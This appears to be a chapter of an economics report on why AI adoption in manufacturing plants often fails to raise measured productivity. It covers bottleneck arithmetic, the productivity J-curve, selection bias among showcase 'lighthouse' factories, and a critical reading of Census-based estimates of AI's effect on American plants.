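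The European evidence also suggests that cost has become a less important barrier. Cette and colleagues studied AI adoption in 24 manufacturing and service industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025, allowing for lasting differences between countries and between industries. Adoption was lower where more firms reported what they call mismatch, meaning a lack of data or expertise, incompatible technology or no apparent use for AI. This link grew stronger over time, while the links with cost and legal, ethical and privacy concerns weakened.

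However, the strength of such a link does not show how many firms face the problem. If high costs held back every industry equally, a comparison between industries would show no link. Cette and colleagues also warn that cause and effect may run the other way, since firms may discover that they lack the skills for AI only after they start using it.

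## Why might a better machine or model fail to raise output per worker?

When AI works in a plant, the first effect is usually that one machine breaks down less often or one station scraps fewer parts. Output per worker across the whole plant may rise by less, or not at all, because another station already limits production or customers do not want more goods. The plant may also need so many people to build the new system that any gain takes years to appear.

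### The slowest station

Engineers often rate a machine by its overall equipment effectiveness (OEE):

OEE = availability × speed × quality

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is availability multiplied by speed and quality. Availability is the share of planned production time in which the machine runs, speed is how fast it runs compared with its rated speed, and quality is the share of its output that meets specification. A machine rated at 100 units an hour could make 800 units in an eight-hour shift. If it runs for 80% of the shift, at 95% of its rated speed and with 98% good parts, its OEE is 74.5% and it makes about 596 good units. Predictive maintenance can raise availability, better settings can raise speed, and removing the cause of defects can raise quality.

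Improving one station may raise a production line's output by less than it raises the station's own capacity. Suppose station A makes 100 units an hour when it runs, with no defects, and runs 80% of the time, so it averages 80 units an hour. It feeds station B, which never breaks down and can handle 86 units an hour. A model that predicts A's failures lets it run 88% of the time, so A could now average 88 units an hour, or 10% more. The line's output rises only to 86, a gain of 7.5%, because B is now the bottleneck. Increasing A's running time further would not raise the line's output.

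These averages assume that the plant can store enough parts between the stations to keep B running while A is down. Without that storage, B stops whenever A does, and A can never run faster than B.

| | A runs 80% of the time | A runs 88% of the time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample storage between stations | 80 units an hour | 86 | 7.5% |
| No storage | 68.8 | 75.7 | 10% |

The model brings a larger percentage gain in the plant without storage, but that plant would do better with a rack between the stations. The rack alone would raise output from 68.8 to 80 units an hour, or 16%, though it would take up floor space and tie up money in unfinished parts.

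The bottleneck also affects the value of inspection. If 5% of A's parts are faulty and the plant inspects only at the end of the line, B wastes 5% of its time on scrap, and the line ships 81.7 good units an hour. If a camera removes the faulty parts before they reach B, the line can ship 83.6, which is all the good parts A can make. Earlier inspection raises output here because it frees time at the bottleneck, whereas inspection normally doesn't produce more good parts.

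Suppose 20 people work on this line, and better maintenance raises their output from 4 to 4.3 units per hour worked. If the plant hires one technician to look after the sensors and the model, 21 people make 86 units an hour, or about 4.1 each, and the gain in labour productivity shrinks from 7.5% to 2.4%.

### When customers don't want more

The line may also be able to make more than the plant can sell. If customers buy 3,200 units a week, the old line needed 40 hours to make them and the improved one needs 37.2. What happens to labour productivity depends on what the plant does with the other 2.8 hours:

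- If it cuts everyone's hours, output per hour rises by 7.5%, but output per worker stays the same.
- If it pays the workers for 40 hours and has nothing else for them to do, neither measure changes.
- If it moves people to other useful work or employs fewer of them, both measures can rise.

A small saving in labour is hard to turn into a staff cut. The line needs about 7% less labour, which is 1.4 of its 20 workers, and every station may still need its operator. A plant that relies on overtime can cut overtime first. Otherwise, the plant may not benefit until demand grows or someone leaves.

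Savings on materials, energy or outside repairs raise value added even if the plant sells no more than before.

### The productivity J-curve

New technology can also make productivity look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this can happen with general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To use them well, companies have to train people, redesign their processes and build up data. That work costs money now and produces something of lasting value, but measures of output miss most of it.

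Suppose the hypothetical plant with 100 workers and $15 million in value added moves ten workers from production to data systems for a year, where they connect old machines, label defects and rewrite procedures. If production falls in proportion, value added drops to $13.5 million and measured labour productivity drops by 10%, from $150,000 to $135,000 per worker. But the plant has also built systems that cost it $1.5 million in lost production. If those systems are worth what they cost, its true output is still $15 million.

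The next year, all ten return to production. The plant now has 5% more capital than its accounts show, which raises output by about 1.6% if α, the response of output to capital, is one third. Value added rises to about $15.25 million and measured productivity to $152,500 per worker. The plant appears to have become more efficient because its accounts omit some of its equipment.

In symbols, let V be the value added that statisticians count and H the value of the hidden systems built that year. Let K be the capital they count and S the stock of hidden systems. With everything counted, total factor productivity (TFP), or A, is given by

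ln A = ln(V + H) − α ln(K + S) − (1−α) ln L

The measured version leaves out H and S, so

ln A_measured − ln A = ln[V / (V + H)] + α ln[(K + S) / K].

The first term is negative while the plant is building its systems, and the second is positive once it has them. In the first year H is $1.5 million and S is zero, so measured TFP is 10% too low. In the second year H is zero and S is $1.5 million, so measured TFP is 1.6% too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises above zero in a rough J shape.

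For growth rates, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson derive a formula that also applies to a whole economy. With one type of capital, it is

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_K − g_I).

Here z is the price of a unit of visible investment, such as a computer, and λ is its full value to the company, including the hidden training and reorganisation that go with it. I is the number of units bought in a year, Y is measured output, and g_K and g_I are the growth rates of the capital stock and of investment.

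Suppose each dollar of visible investment comes with two dollars of hidden investment, and visible investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%, measured growth in total factor productivity is too low by 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment then levels off while the capital stock still grows by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.4 points a year. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, even if companies keep making hidden investments.

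Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson examined whether unmeasured investment in AI could explain slow growth in the United States. Annual GDP growth fell from 2.72% in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017, a difference worth about $107 billion of output in 2017. They compared this with an estimate that companies had visibly invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016. To account for the whole shortfall, unmeasured investment would have to be 2.7 to 4.1 times the visible amount. They considered that possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when companies had invested much less in AI. In a revised version of the working paper, they called the AI effects "small but growing".

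Their estimates for older technology are much larger. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that, because of hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, true American TFP was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. That figure covers the whole economy, not just factories, and is little evidence about AI.

The value of λ is the weakest part of these calculations because nobody can observe hidden investment directly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from what investors pay for companies. In their simplest comparison, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with about $2.90 of market value. The figure fell to about $1.85 when they compared each company with itself over time and controlled for spending on sales and administration. Investors may value a company highly because it has well-trained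 staff and good processes, but also because it faces little competition or because they are too optimistic.

### Unmeasured output and lost output

A dip in productivity can also be real. Suppose a new inspection camera rejects sound parts for a month before anyone corrects its threshold, and the plant loses $200,000 of value added. If statisticians could count every hidden data system, the 10% dip in the earlier example would disappear from the figures, but this loss would remain because the plant built nothing with the money.

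The model includes real losses called adjustment costs, the output a company gives up when it installs new capital quickly. But λ includes both these costs and the hidden assets, so we cannot tell from share prices how much of a dip is lost output and how much is unmeasured investment. Data from inside plants are more useful for separating the two. McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses among American factories that adopted AI to costly adjustment, not just mismeasurement.

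In the J-curve model, hidden investments are worth what they cost, so the higher output that follows makes up for the dip. A real loss may never be recovered. Some plants will spend a year building a system that never works well, and in that year their productivity figures will look just like those of a plant at the bottom of a J-curve. The J-curve is therefore a weak defence of a disappointing project unless other evidence, such as a falling scrap rate, shows that the system is starting to work.

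The same problem applies to whole economies. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson acknowledge that slow growth may instead mean that optimism about the new technology is unfounded. A dip in productivity fits both explanations, and only a later rise would favour theirs.

### How long electrification took

The usual historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The layout of the shafts limited where the machines could stand. Many factories had several storeys, partly to keep the machines close to the engine.

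At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This could save fuel, but people worked much as before. The larger change came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a sound building to do this, so much of the change waited for new factories. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, citing the economic historian Paul David, write that it took a generation to reinvent the layout of factories.

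A plant that adds a predictive model to one machine and changes nothing else resembles a factory that replaced only its steam engine. By analogy, larger gains may come when plants reorganise around AI, for example by changing how they schedule repairs or where they inspect parts.

However, electrification is a poor guide to how likely such gains are, because economists study it for having succeeded and pay less attention to technologies that required years of reorganisation and then disappointed. It is also a poor guide to timing, because software can spread faster than buildings wear out, although a model that needs new sensors or a different production line cannot.

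### Predictive analytics in American plants

A study of predictive analytics, or forecasting from past data, provides more direct evidence that the rest of the plant matters. For *The Power of Prediction* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran worked with the Census Bureau to add questions to a 2015 survey of more than 30,000 American factories. The law required plants to answer, and about 71% did. Managers reported how often their plant relied on forecasts of demand, production, staffing and the like in 2015, on a scale from never to daily, and recalled the same for 2010.

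Among plants with data for both years, the share using analytics rose from 73% in 2010 to 80% in 2015. Most plants used it only lightly, typically once a year or once a month. Machine learning could produce the forecasts, but few American firms used it even in 2018, so the study is mainly about conventional statistics.

The researchers estimated

ln(sales) = β × (uses analytics) + terms for labour, capital, materials and energy + controls,

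comparing plants in the same narrow industry and year. Setup paperboard boxes and folding paperboard boxes, for instance, counted as separate industries. With few controls, plants that used analytics had 2.9% higher sales for the same inputs. The gap fell to 1.45% after the researchers allowed for computer equipment, workers' education, production method and management practices. For an average plant with sales of about $32 million, these gaps are worth $918,000 and $464,000 a year.

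These estimates hold capital and materials constant, so they don't measure gains in output per worker and are closer to gains in TFP. When the researchers used value added instead of sales, the gap was 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 4.0%. They say the results also hold for labour productivity but don't give the size of the effect. Sales are also measured in dollars, so some of the gap may come from higher prices.

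#### Did the forecasts cause the gain?

Better plants may be more likely to use analytics. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable: whether government agencies helped decide what data a plant collected. They did at about a quarter of plants. Environmental rules, for example, require some paper mills and refineries to monitor their emissions continuously. A plant that has to install monitoring equipment and train people to use the data may also start making forecasts, even if it didn't expect them to raise profits.

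Plants with such requirements used analytics more often. With this method, each step up in frequency, such as from yearly to monthly, raised sales for given inputs by 5.1%, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary comparison. The researchers suggest that errors in the survey answers make the ordinary estimate too low, or that the plants that respond to the requirements gain the most.

Another explanation is that mandatory data collection helps plants in ways other than forecasting. In the researchers' own example, a safety drive that began at the aluminium company Alcoa in the late 1980s produced data on accidents and the condition of equipment. Managers tracked performance more often and linked it to their pay, and productivity improved. This improvement could have come from better supervision and maintenance, without any forecasts. The researchers control for several management practices, but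 probably not for everything that new data make possible. The 5.1% figure is also too large to apply to plants in general, since it would imply that going from no use to daily use raises sales by more than 20%.

The timing of the gains is more convincing evidence that analytics caused them. Plants that adopted analytics between 2010 and 2015 performed about as well as non-users until 2013. They were ahead of non-users by 2014 and had caught up with earlier adopters by 2016. If plants had bought analytics because they were already doing well, their lead should have appeared sooner. But a new manager who introduced analytics along with other improvements could produce the same pattern.

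These later adopters showed no clear dip before their gains, but this is weak evidence against a J-curve. The researchers didn't know exactly which year each plant adopted, and averaging plants at different stages could hide a dip.

#### Which plants gained

Gains varied widely between plants around the average. The researchers compared plants with and without each of three characteristics that they expected to make forecasts more useful.

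| Characteristic | Gain with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment in the top tenth of plants | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of workers with a bachelor's degree in the top quarter | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Continuous-flow or cellular production | 3.1% | 0.1% |

In cellular production, a group of machines makes a family of similar parts. The researchers combined it with continuous flow because both keep material moving efficiently, usually with few products and high volumes. Such plants often have many sensors and steady conditions, so past data remain a good guide to the future. Their equipment is also expensive, so downtime is costly and warnings of it are valuable.

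None of the gains in the last column is statistically different from zero. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran conclude that analytics brings gains only in plants with at least one of the three characteristics. This goes further than the table, which shows results for one characteristic at a time. A plant without much computer equipment might still have educated workers, and the study has no separate estimate for plants with none of the three. The evidence is also weaker for computer equipment than for production method, since the difference between 4.1% and 0.8% is only marginally significant.

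Still, the general pattern is plausible, and it matters because a plant can buy computers within months and hire engineers within a year or two but can rarely change how it produces. Fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to continuous flow between 2010 and 2015. A job shop that makes small batches of many products may therefore gain little from a forecasting tool that works well in a refinery.

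The study may also miss some benefits to flexible plants. Developing new products can lower a plant's measured productivity while helping the rest of the company. The study didn't examine whether analytics helps plants stay in business.

### The showcase factories

Some factories report gains far above 1% to 3%. The best-known examples belong to the Global Lighthouse Network, which the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm McKinsey founded in 2018 to recognise advanced industrial sites. Sixteen awards in June 2026 brought the network to 238 sites, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Global Lighthouse Sites Demonstrate How AI Is Rewiring Manufacturing* (2026). McKinsey's *The continuing evolution of the Global Lighthouse Network* reports that the 12 sites added in September 2025 had raised labour productivity by an average of 40%.

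The new members include Rockwell's Singapore factory, which makes more than 1,000 products and switches between them over 20,000 times a year. It increased units made per person-hour by 43% and cut defects by 35% after introducing more than 50 digital and AI tools.

This is a large gain in labour productivity, but it is hard to say how much came from AI. The tools included flexible automation, AI quality control and smarter maintenance. If 50 tools had contributed equally, each would have added only about 0.7%. New robots also add capital, so output per worker could rise by much more than total factor productivity (TFP). In a factory with so many products, units per person-hour can also rise because customers order more of the simple ones.

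Rockwell is also the only one of the six sites in the June announcement's productivity category with a figure for output per hour worked. The others list improvements such as shorter lead times, lower costs or less inventory. Taiji, a Chinese maker of traditional medicines, reports a 13% rise in OEE, but the two-station line shows that the plant's output doesn't necessarily rise as much.

Older figures show a similar gap between operational and financial improvements. According to McKinsey's *Global Lighthouse Network*, a page from about 2021, the network's 44 members at the time reported improvements of 50% to 60% in operational indicators but 15% to 20% in financial ones. Bottlenecks and limited demand could explain part of this gap, although the two kinds of indicator aren't directly comparable.

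Growing demand probably made some gains easier. Orders from data centres were rising rapidly at the Schneider Electric plant in El Paso, Texas, and a shipyard in Haimen, China, increased its throughput 2.6-fold as demand grew for gas carriers and other lower-emission ships. A plant with full order books can produce more with its existing staff, while a plant with flat sales would have to cut hours for the same gain.

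### Why the winners can't show the average

Even if every figure is accurate, the World Economic Forum's Global Lighthouse Network cannot show what AI does for a typical factory, because it selects members partly because their performance improved. Companies apply for membership, and the Forum's *Application Resources* states that a site must already have achieved a significant impact on several key indicators, so a factory that bought the same tools and gained nothing would not qualify. Sites usually introduce 10 to 30 or more solutions, and a panel of experts assesses the "top" ones. The Forum's *Global Lighthouse Network* page says that most organisations are struggling to scale up such technology.

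A simple calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 1,000 factories adopt AI, and over the next few years their labour productivity changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as winning large orders, losing their best managers or replacing old machines. These changes average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A jury then gives awards to the 20 factories with the largest gains.

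| True effect of AI on every factory | Average change, all 1,000 | Average change, 20 winners |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −5% | +31% |
| None | 0% | +36% |
| +5% | +5% | +41% |

The winners look impressive in every case, even when AI makes every factory less productive. A real jury considers more than one number, so its selection would be less extreme. The actual spread between factories is also unknown. Still, an average gain of 40% among winners is compatible with a wide range of effects among all adopters, including none, although the example doesn't show that the network's gains are luck.

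An independent panel can make the awards fair, but neither the panel nor checks on each site's figures can solve this problem, because the missing information is about factories that never applied. The membership is also unusual in its geography. *China Has World’s Most Lighthouse Factories* (Miao, 2026) reports that 101 of the more than 220 members in January 2026 were in China.

The reported gains also come from before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and many of the sites changed their training, job design and working methods at the same time. The World Economic Forum's *5 takeaways from the world’s largest dataset on industrial transformation* (2025) draws on more than 1,000 cases from the network and attributes success less to single technologies than to how "processes, people and systems evolve together". That fits the findings on predictive analytics, but it also makes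 it harder to tell how much of the gain came from AI.

A manager whose plant spends hours each day switching between products could get ideas from how Rockwell's showcase factory handles 20,000 changeovers a year. But to forecast the return on the same tools, the manager would also need results from factories that tried them and won no award.

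## What happened to productivity in American plants that adopted AI?

The Census Bureau's 2021 plant survey covers factories whether they gained from AI, lost by it or never used it, so, unlike awards, it isn't limited to successful cases. McElheran and colleagues linked the survey answers to the plants' accounts. They found that plants with more AI were slightly less productive than similar plants, while firms that already used AI in 2017 grew a little faster over the next four years. They also report a much larger loss, 44% of total factor productivity (TFP), for a small group of plants. These figures come from the study's December 2025 version, which is still labeled "preliminary", and cover AI used by 2021, before generative AI spread.

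### The data and the AI index

The plant data cover the same factories, about 28,500 of them, as the 2021 adoption figures. The average factory was 29 years old and made $11 million in profit. The researchers weighted the 22.8% adoption rate to represent all American plants.

The firm data cover about 55,000 manufacturers, including many with a single plant. The firms reported their 2017 AI use in a 2018 survey, which used the narrower definition of AI that covers only particular technologies. Data on their sales, workers and equipment come from the 2012 and 2017 economic censuses, and tax records show how their employment and sales changed up to 2021.

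To measure AI use in 2021, the researchers gave each plant a 1 for every function or technology in which it used AI and a 0 for every other one. They then standardised each item,

z = (x − average) / standard deviation,

added up the results and standardised the total, so that the average plant scores 0 and a difference of 1 is one standard deviation. Suppose 10% of plants use AI for maintenance and 2% use speech recognition. A plant that uses both gets 3 points for maintenance and 7 for speech recognition, so the rarer use counts for more than twice as much. The index ignores how heavily a plant relies on each use, because a camera on one line earns the same score as cameras on every line. The study's results are for a difference of one standard deviation, which doesn't correspond to any particular step, such as installing a first AI system.

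### Similar plants in 2021

The simplest analysis estimates

ln(value added) = β × AI index + controls + error.

The answer depends heavily on the controls. Each row of the table keeps the controls from the rows above it.

| Controls added | Value added with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Use of other analytics | 10.2% higher |
| Computer equipment and cloud spending | 8.1% higher |
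| Number of workers, industry, energy use, multi-plant firm | 0.6% higher |
| Management, education, production method, unions, headquarters | 0.4% lower |
| Plant age | 0.3% lower |
| Capital | 1.3% lower |

The first two figures are large mainly because big plants use more AI and also produce more. When the researchers hold the number of workers constant, and so compare output per worker, the difference nearly disappears. Holding capital constant as well makes it a comparison of TFP. Of the last four figures, only the 1.33% loss of TFP is statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.7% to almost zero.

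In 2021, plants with more AI produced about as much per worker as similar plants, but they had more equipment. For a hypothetical plant with $15 million in value added, a 1.33% loss would be about $200,000 a year.

Part of the 1.33% gap may have existed before AI had any effect. Plants that used more AI in 2021 had, if anything, been slightly less productive in 2019, although the evidence for this is weak. Struggling plants may have turned to AI in the hope of catching up. Economists usually worry about the opposite problem, that good plants adopt new technology first and make it look better than it is. McElheran and colleagues point out that this would hide a loss, so it could not explain one.

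### Firms compared with themselves

With the firm data, the researchers could compare each firm's results in 2017 with its own results in 2012:

ln(value added)_f,t = β × AI_f,t + controls + D_f + error

Here f is the firm, t is the year and D_f is a constant for each firm. The constant absorbs anything that stays the same over the five years, such as a good location or a well-known brand. The researchers assume that no firm used AI in 2012, since few did even in 2017.

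Firms with one standard deviation more AI lost about 1.9% of value added relative to other firms, after accounting for their workers and capital (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.8%). Sales fell by 2.6% on the same basis. Profits fell by about $4 million, compared with average profits of $19.5 million, but this result is only marginally significant.

This estimate is the study's most convincing evidence of a productivity loss. It roughly agrees with the comparison of plants, although it covers different years and mostly different kinds of business. McElheran and colleagues think the true loss was larger, because errors in measuring AI use push such estimates towards zero. However, a firm that adopts AI may be making other changes at the same time. If it opens a new plant with AI cameras, its productivity may fall while staff learn to run the plant, as it would have without the cameras.

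### Where the 44% comes from

To deal with differences that these comparisons cannot remove, the researchers used an instrumental variable. The instrument is whether a manager, when asked in the survey about barriers to AI, did not name a lack of AI expertise at the plant. They argue that this answer is related to how much AI a plant uses but otherwise has no link to its productivity. Most plant managers had held their jobs for more than five years, so their employers are unlikely to have chosen them for their AI skills. The analysis also controls for workers' education and management practices.

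The estimate comes from a simple division. Plants whose managers did not name expertise scored 0.083 higher on the AI index than comparable plants, and the logarithm of their value added per worker was 0.064 lower, a gap of about 6.2%. If AI is the only reason for this gap, one full standard deviation of AI changes the logarithm by

−0.0639 / 0.0827 ≈ −0.77.

The estimate of −0.77 corresponds to a 54% loss of labour productivity, because e^(−0.77) ≈ 0.46. When the researchers also control for capital, the estimate is −0.587, a 44% loss of total factor productivity, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 65%.

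| Comparison | Change in TFP for one standard deviation more AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | −1.3% | −2.7% to about 0 |
| Firms over time, 2012 to 2017 | −1.9% | −2.8% to −0.9% |
| Plants, with the instrument, 2021 | −44% | −65% to −13% |

The last estimate applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise. It excludes plants that would adopt AI anyway and hire the experts they needed, as well as plants that would not want AI even with experts on staff. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the plants it applies to make up about 3% of the sample, or roughly 850 plants.

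Compared with the average plant, these plants are more likely to belong to a multi-plant firm and to spend heavily on cloud computing. But they are 60% less likely to be highly digitalised and 48% less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. The researchers suggest that the plants had too little good data to train their models and less support from senior managers. In MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran says firms that are already digital have "a much easier ride".

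### Is a 44% loss believable?

The estimates made with the instrument seem too large to take literally. An increase in AI use of one standard deviation would reduce a plant's profit by $11.3 million, about as much as the average plant earns, and its workforce by 43%. If the workforce and labour productivity both fell by the estimated amounts, value added would fall by about three quarters. Some AI projects do go badly wrong, but people would surely have noticed if hundreds of plants had lost most of their output.

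McElheran and colleagues give three reasons why the estimate could be much larger than the others. The instrument leaves out the plants with the most to gain, since those would have adopted AI anyway. It also corrects for errors in the AI index, which make the ordinary estimate too small. Finally, they cite a field experiment in Indian factories by Bloom and colleagues (2013), which implies that improving management by one standard deviation raises TFP by about 60%.

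The 44% estimate plausibly reflects the plants with the most to gain, so it is a poor guide to the effect on a typical adopter. Measurement error can explain only a small part of the difference between the estimates. The estimate with the instrument is about 44 times as large as the ordinary one, and for measurement error to explain all of that, almost 98% of the variation in the index among comparable plants would have to be noise. The Indian experiment shows that a change in how a factory works can have a very large effect, but it does not show that AI had one.

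A bigger problem is that the instrument changes AI use very little, and dividing by that small change multiplies any productivity gap between the two groups of plants by 12. If the groups differed in productivity by 1% for some other reason, the calculation would turn this into an 11% loss from AI.

Such a difference is plausible. Only 12% of managers named expertise, while most of the others named cost or the lack of a use for AI. AI may be too expensive for a plant because the plant is doing badly, while a manager who names expertise may run a successful plant with enough money for AI and a good use for it. In that case, plants whose managers didn't name expertise would be less productive on average even if AI had no effect.

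The researchers made several checks, including whether a lack of AI expertise was a sign of general incompetence. If it were, the plants that named this lack should have been less productive, but they were more productive. This check addresses one possible bias but not the opposite one just described. It also isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same 6.2% gap that produces the large estimate.

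Another check uses a different answer to the same question, "AI is widely used", as the instrument. Plants that gave this answer scored 0.60 higher on the AI index. The estimated effect of AI on their labour productivity was a gain of about 7%, with a confidence interval from −2% to +16%. McElheran and colleagues take this to show that the question doesn't automatically produce a negative result. They also expect managers who foresee large gains to adopt AI widely, so the estimate may be too favourable. Still, it gives no sign that AI was sharply lowering heavy users' productivity in 2021.

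The most direct check uses job shops and single-plant firms. In both groups, plants that named expertise used about as much AI as those that didn't. If naming expertise is related to productivity only through AI, productivity should not differ either. The researchers found productivity gaps of only 2.1% and 1.1%, neither statistically significant. But the confidence intervals run from about −8% to +4% for job shops and from −6% to +5% for single-plant firms. Both include the 6.2% gap found among all plants, so the test could easily have missed a bias large enough to explain the whole result.

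The 44% figure is therefore weak evidence of how large AI's effect was, even in the plants it covers. The losses of 1% to 2% are better supported and cover far more businesses.

### Unfinished stock, robots and workers

McElheran and colleagues used the same instrument to study how AI changes the way a plant works.

| | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI | Average plant |
|---|---|---|
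| Yearly change in unfinished stock | $2.9 million more | $445,000 |
| Industrial robots | about 51% more | 1.7 |
| Workers | about 43% fewer | 171 |

These results fit the idea that AI disrupts production at first. Many American plants follow lean production, which keeps little stock between stations so that a problem at one station quickly shows up at the next. Staff who don't yet trust a new system may build up stock as a precaution, or parts may pile up because one station has become faster than its neighbours. If AI speeds up one step, the plant may also need robots at another step to keep up, and these may replace workers.

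The directions of these effects are plausible, but their sizes are as doubtful as the 44% because they depend on the same instrument. The increase in unfinished stock could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $5.7 million. The figures for robots and workers also compare different plants in the same year, so they don't show that plants cut jobs after adopting AI, although the study describes "labor shedding".

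The pandemic could also have affected the 2021 results. Parts shortages left many factories with unfinished goods that year, and others struggled to hire. McElheran and colleagues compare plants within the same industry, which removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole industry equally. But their industry groups are broad, and one includes makers of cars, aircraft and ships. If the plants with more AI depended more on scarce computer chips, they would have had more unfinished stock and lower productivity even if AI had no effect.

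The researchers do not list the pandemic as a limitation. The pandemic cannot explain the losses between 2012 and 2017, which is another reason to trust those results more.

### Older plants and lost routines

With the instrument, the estimated loss varies with the kind of plant.

| Plants | Change in labour productivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −54% | −73% to −22% |
| Continuous-flow production | −33% | −59% to +12% |
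| 25 years or older | −76% | −92% to −28% |

The smaller loss at continuous-flow plants fits the earlier finding that such plants gain more from predictive analytics, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference by plant age is stronger. When the researchers estimated the effects for older and younger plants together, the extra loss at older plants was statistically significant, and younger plants showed no clear loss.

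McElheran and colleagues attribute much of this to structured management practices. At older plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered the management score by 0.83 standard deviations relative to younger plants. The weakest areas were the review of performance indicators by non-managers and the number of employees who knew the production targets.

A plant's existing routines can hold valuable knowledge. Levitt and colleagues (2013), whom McElheran and colleagues cite, studied an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards. Managers collected the notes and changed the process, so a problem one worker noticed could be solved for everyone at the same station. A plant that replaces this system with a model that monitors the machines may lose what the workers know before the model has learned enough to make up for it.

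This explanation is sensible, but the survey evidence for it is indirect. The estimates compare management across plants in 2021, so they don't show older plants dropping routines they once had. In the comparison made without the instrument, plants with more AI had stronger routines for monitoring production. Both results can be true if the few plants whose AI use depends on the instrument behave differently from most others, but then the result from those few would be less applicable to the rest.

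McElheran and colleagues put the share of the loss explained by management at about a third in April 2025, and have put it at about half since July 2025. The share rose because they changed the calculation, not because they had new data. In each version, they multiply the 0.83 fall in management by 0.477, the effect of management in the Indian experiment, which gives a loss of about 0.40 on the logarithmic scale. In April, they divided this by the total loss at older plants, 1.133, to get 35%. In the later versions, they first convert both numbers into percentage losses, 32% and 68%, and then divide them.

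But percentage losses can't be divided up like this. A plant that loses 32% of its productivity has 68% left, and it must lose more than half of that for other reasons to end up with 32% of its original productivity. So one third is the better figure, if we accept the estimates behind it.

### Faster growth after 2017

The evidence for a later recovery comes from the firm data. From 2017 to 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in sales per worker. The gain in sales per worker is a total over the four years, or less than 0.1% a year. At that rate, a firm that had lost 1.9% by 2017 would need more than 20 years to make up the loss. The recovery is clearly small beside the loss, although the measures aren't quite the same, since the earlier loss is in value added and allows for capital.

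Age matters in both periods. The researchers' estimates for one standard deviation more AI are approximately

change in value added, 2012–2017 = 0.079 − 0.0307 × ln(age)

extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 = 0.0197 − 0.00514 × ln(age)

where age is the firm's age in years.

| Age of firm | Change in value added, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
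| 13 years | 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0 |

If these formulas hold across the whole age range, young firms gained from the start and kept gaining, while the oldest lost and didn't recover. Only firms in the middle show a dip followed by a rise, and the rise is much smaller than the dip. Young and old firms therefore seem to have had different experiences, rather than all following one J-curve.

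The study's introduction mentions roughly 2% higher productivity growth among younger plants. This matches the formula's value for a one-year-old firm. For a ten-year-old firm, the formula gives a gain of about 0.8%.

Losses also varied with a firm's strategy. Firms with an average strategy lost about 2.4% of value added between 2012 and 2017, while those scoring one point higher on expanding into new products and markets lost about 1%. A focus on low costs or on quality had no measurable effect. McElheran and colleagues argue that growing firms can spread the cost of AI over more output. Firms with new products to sell may also have been doing better for reasons unrelated to AI.

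The growth figures include only firms that survived until 2021. This matters because they are so small. The study measures employment growth as

(E₂₀₂₁ − E₂₀₁₇) / [(E₂₀₂₁ + E₂₀₁₇) / 2],

where E is the number of workers. A firm that closes has E₂₀₂₁ = 0 and a growth rate of −2, or −200%. If one standard deviation more AI raised the chance of closing by just 0.4 percentage points, including the closed firms would wipe out the whole 0.8% advantage in employment. If AI helped firms survive, the true advantage would be larger than the one reported.

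Firms that had a bad year in 2017 would also tend to grow faster afterwards, with or without AI. The researchers reduce this problem by controlling for each firm's sales, employment or sales per worker in 2017. They acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for growth than for early losses, and that selection probably inflates the later results.

The data also don't follow any firm through a complete J-curve. The researchers don't know when each firm or plant adopted AI, so a plant in the 2021 survey could be in its first year with AI or its tenth. They say they cannot identify the point at which the gains outweigh the losses. The 44% loss and the later growth come from different samples with different measures of AI, so they don't belong on a single curve. The 1.9% loss is a fairer comparison with the later growth because both come from the same firm data.

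### Gains at sister plants

AI used at one plant may also benefit the firm's other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in average AI use at a firm's other plants raises a plant's labour productivity by about 40%. They suggest that lessons learned at one plant can help the others, especially if cloud software connects the plants.

A gain of 40% at plants that may not use AI themselves is hard to believe. The estimate uses a second instrument, the number of sister plants whose managers did not name a lack of expertise. Since about 88% of managers did not name it, this number mostly reflects how many plants the firm has. The listed controls include whether a plant belongs to a multi-plant firm, but not how many plants that firm owns. Plants in very large firms may be more productive because they get cheaper materials or better equipment.

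Even a real productivity gain at one plant might not be a gain for the firm as a whole. If AI disrupts production at one plant and lowers its productivity, the firm may move urgent orders to another, whose productivity rises only because its workers produce more to fill those orders.

### Changes in the causal claims

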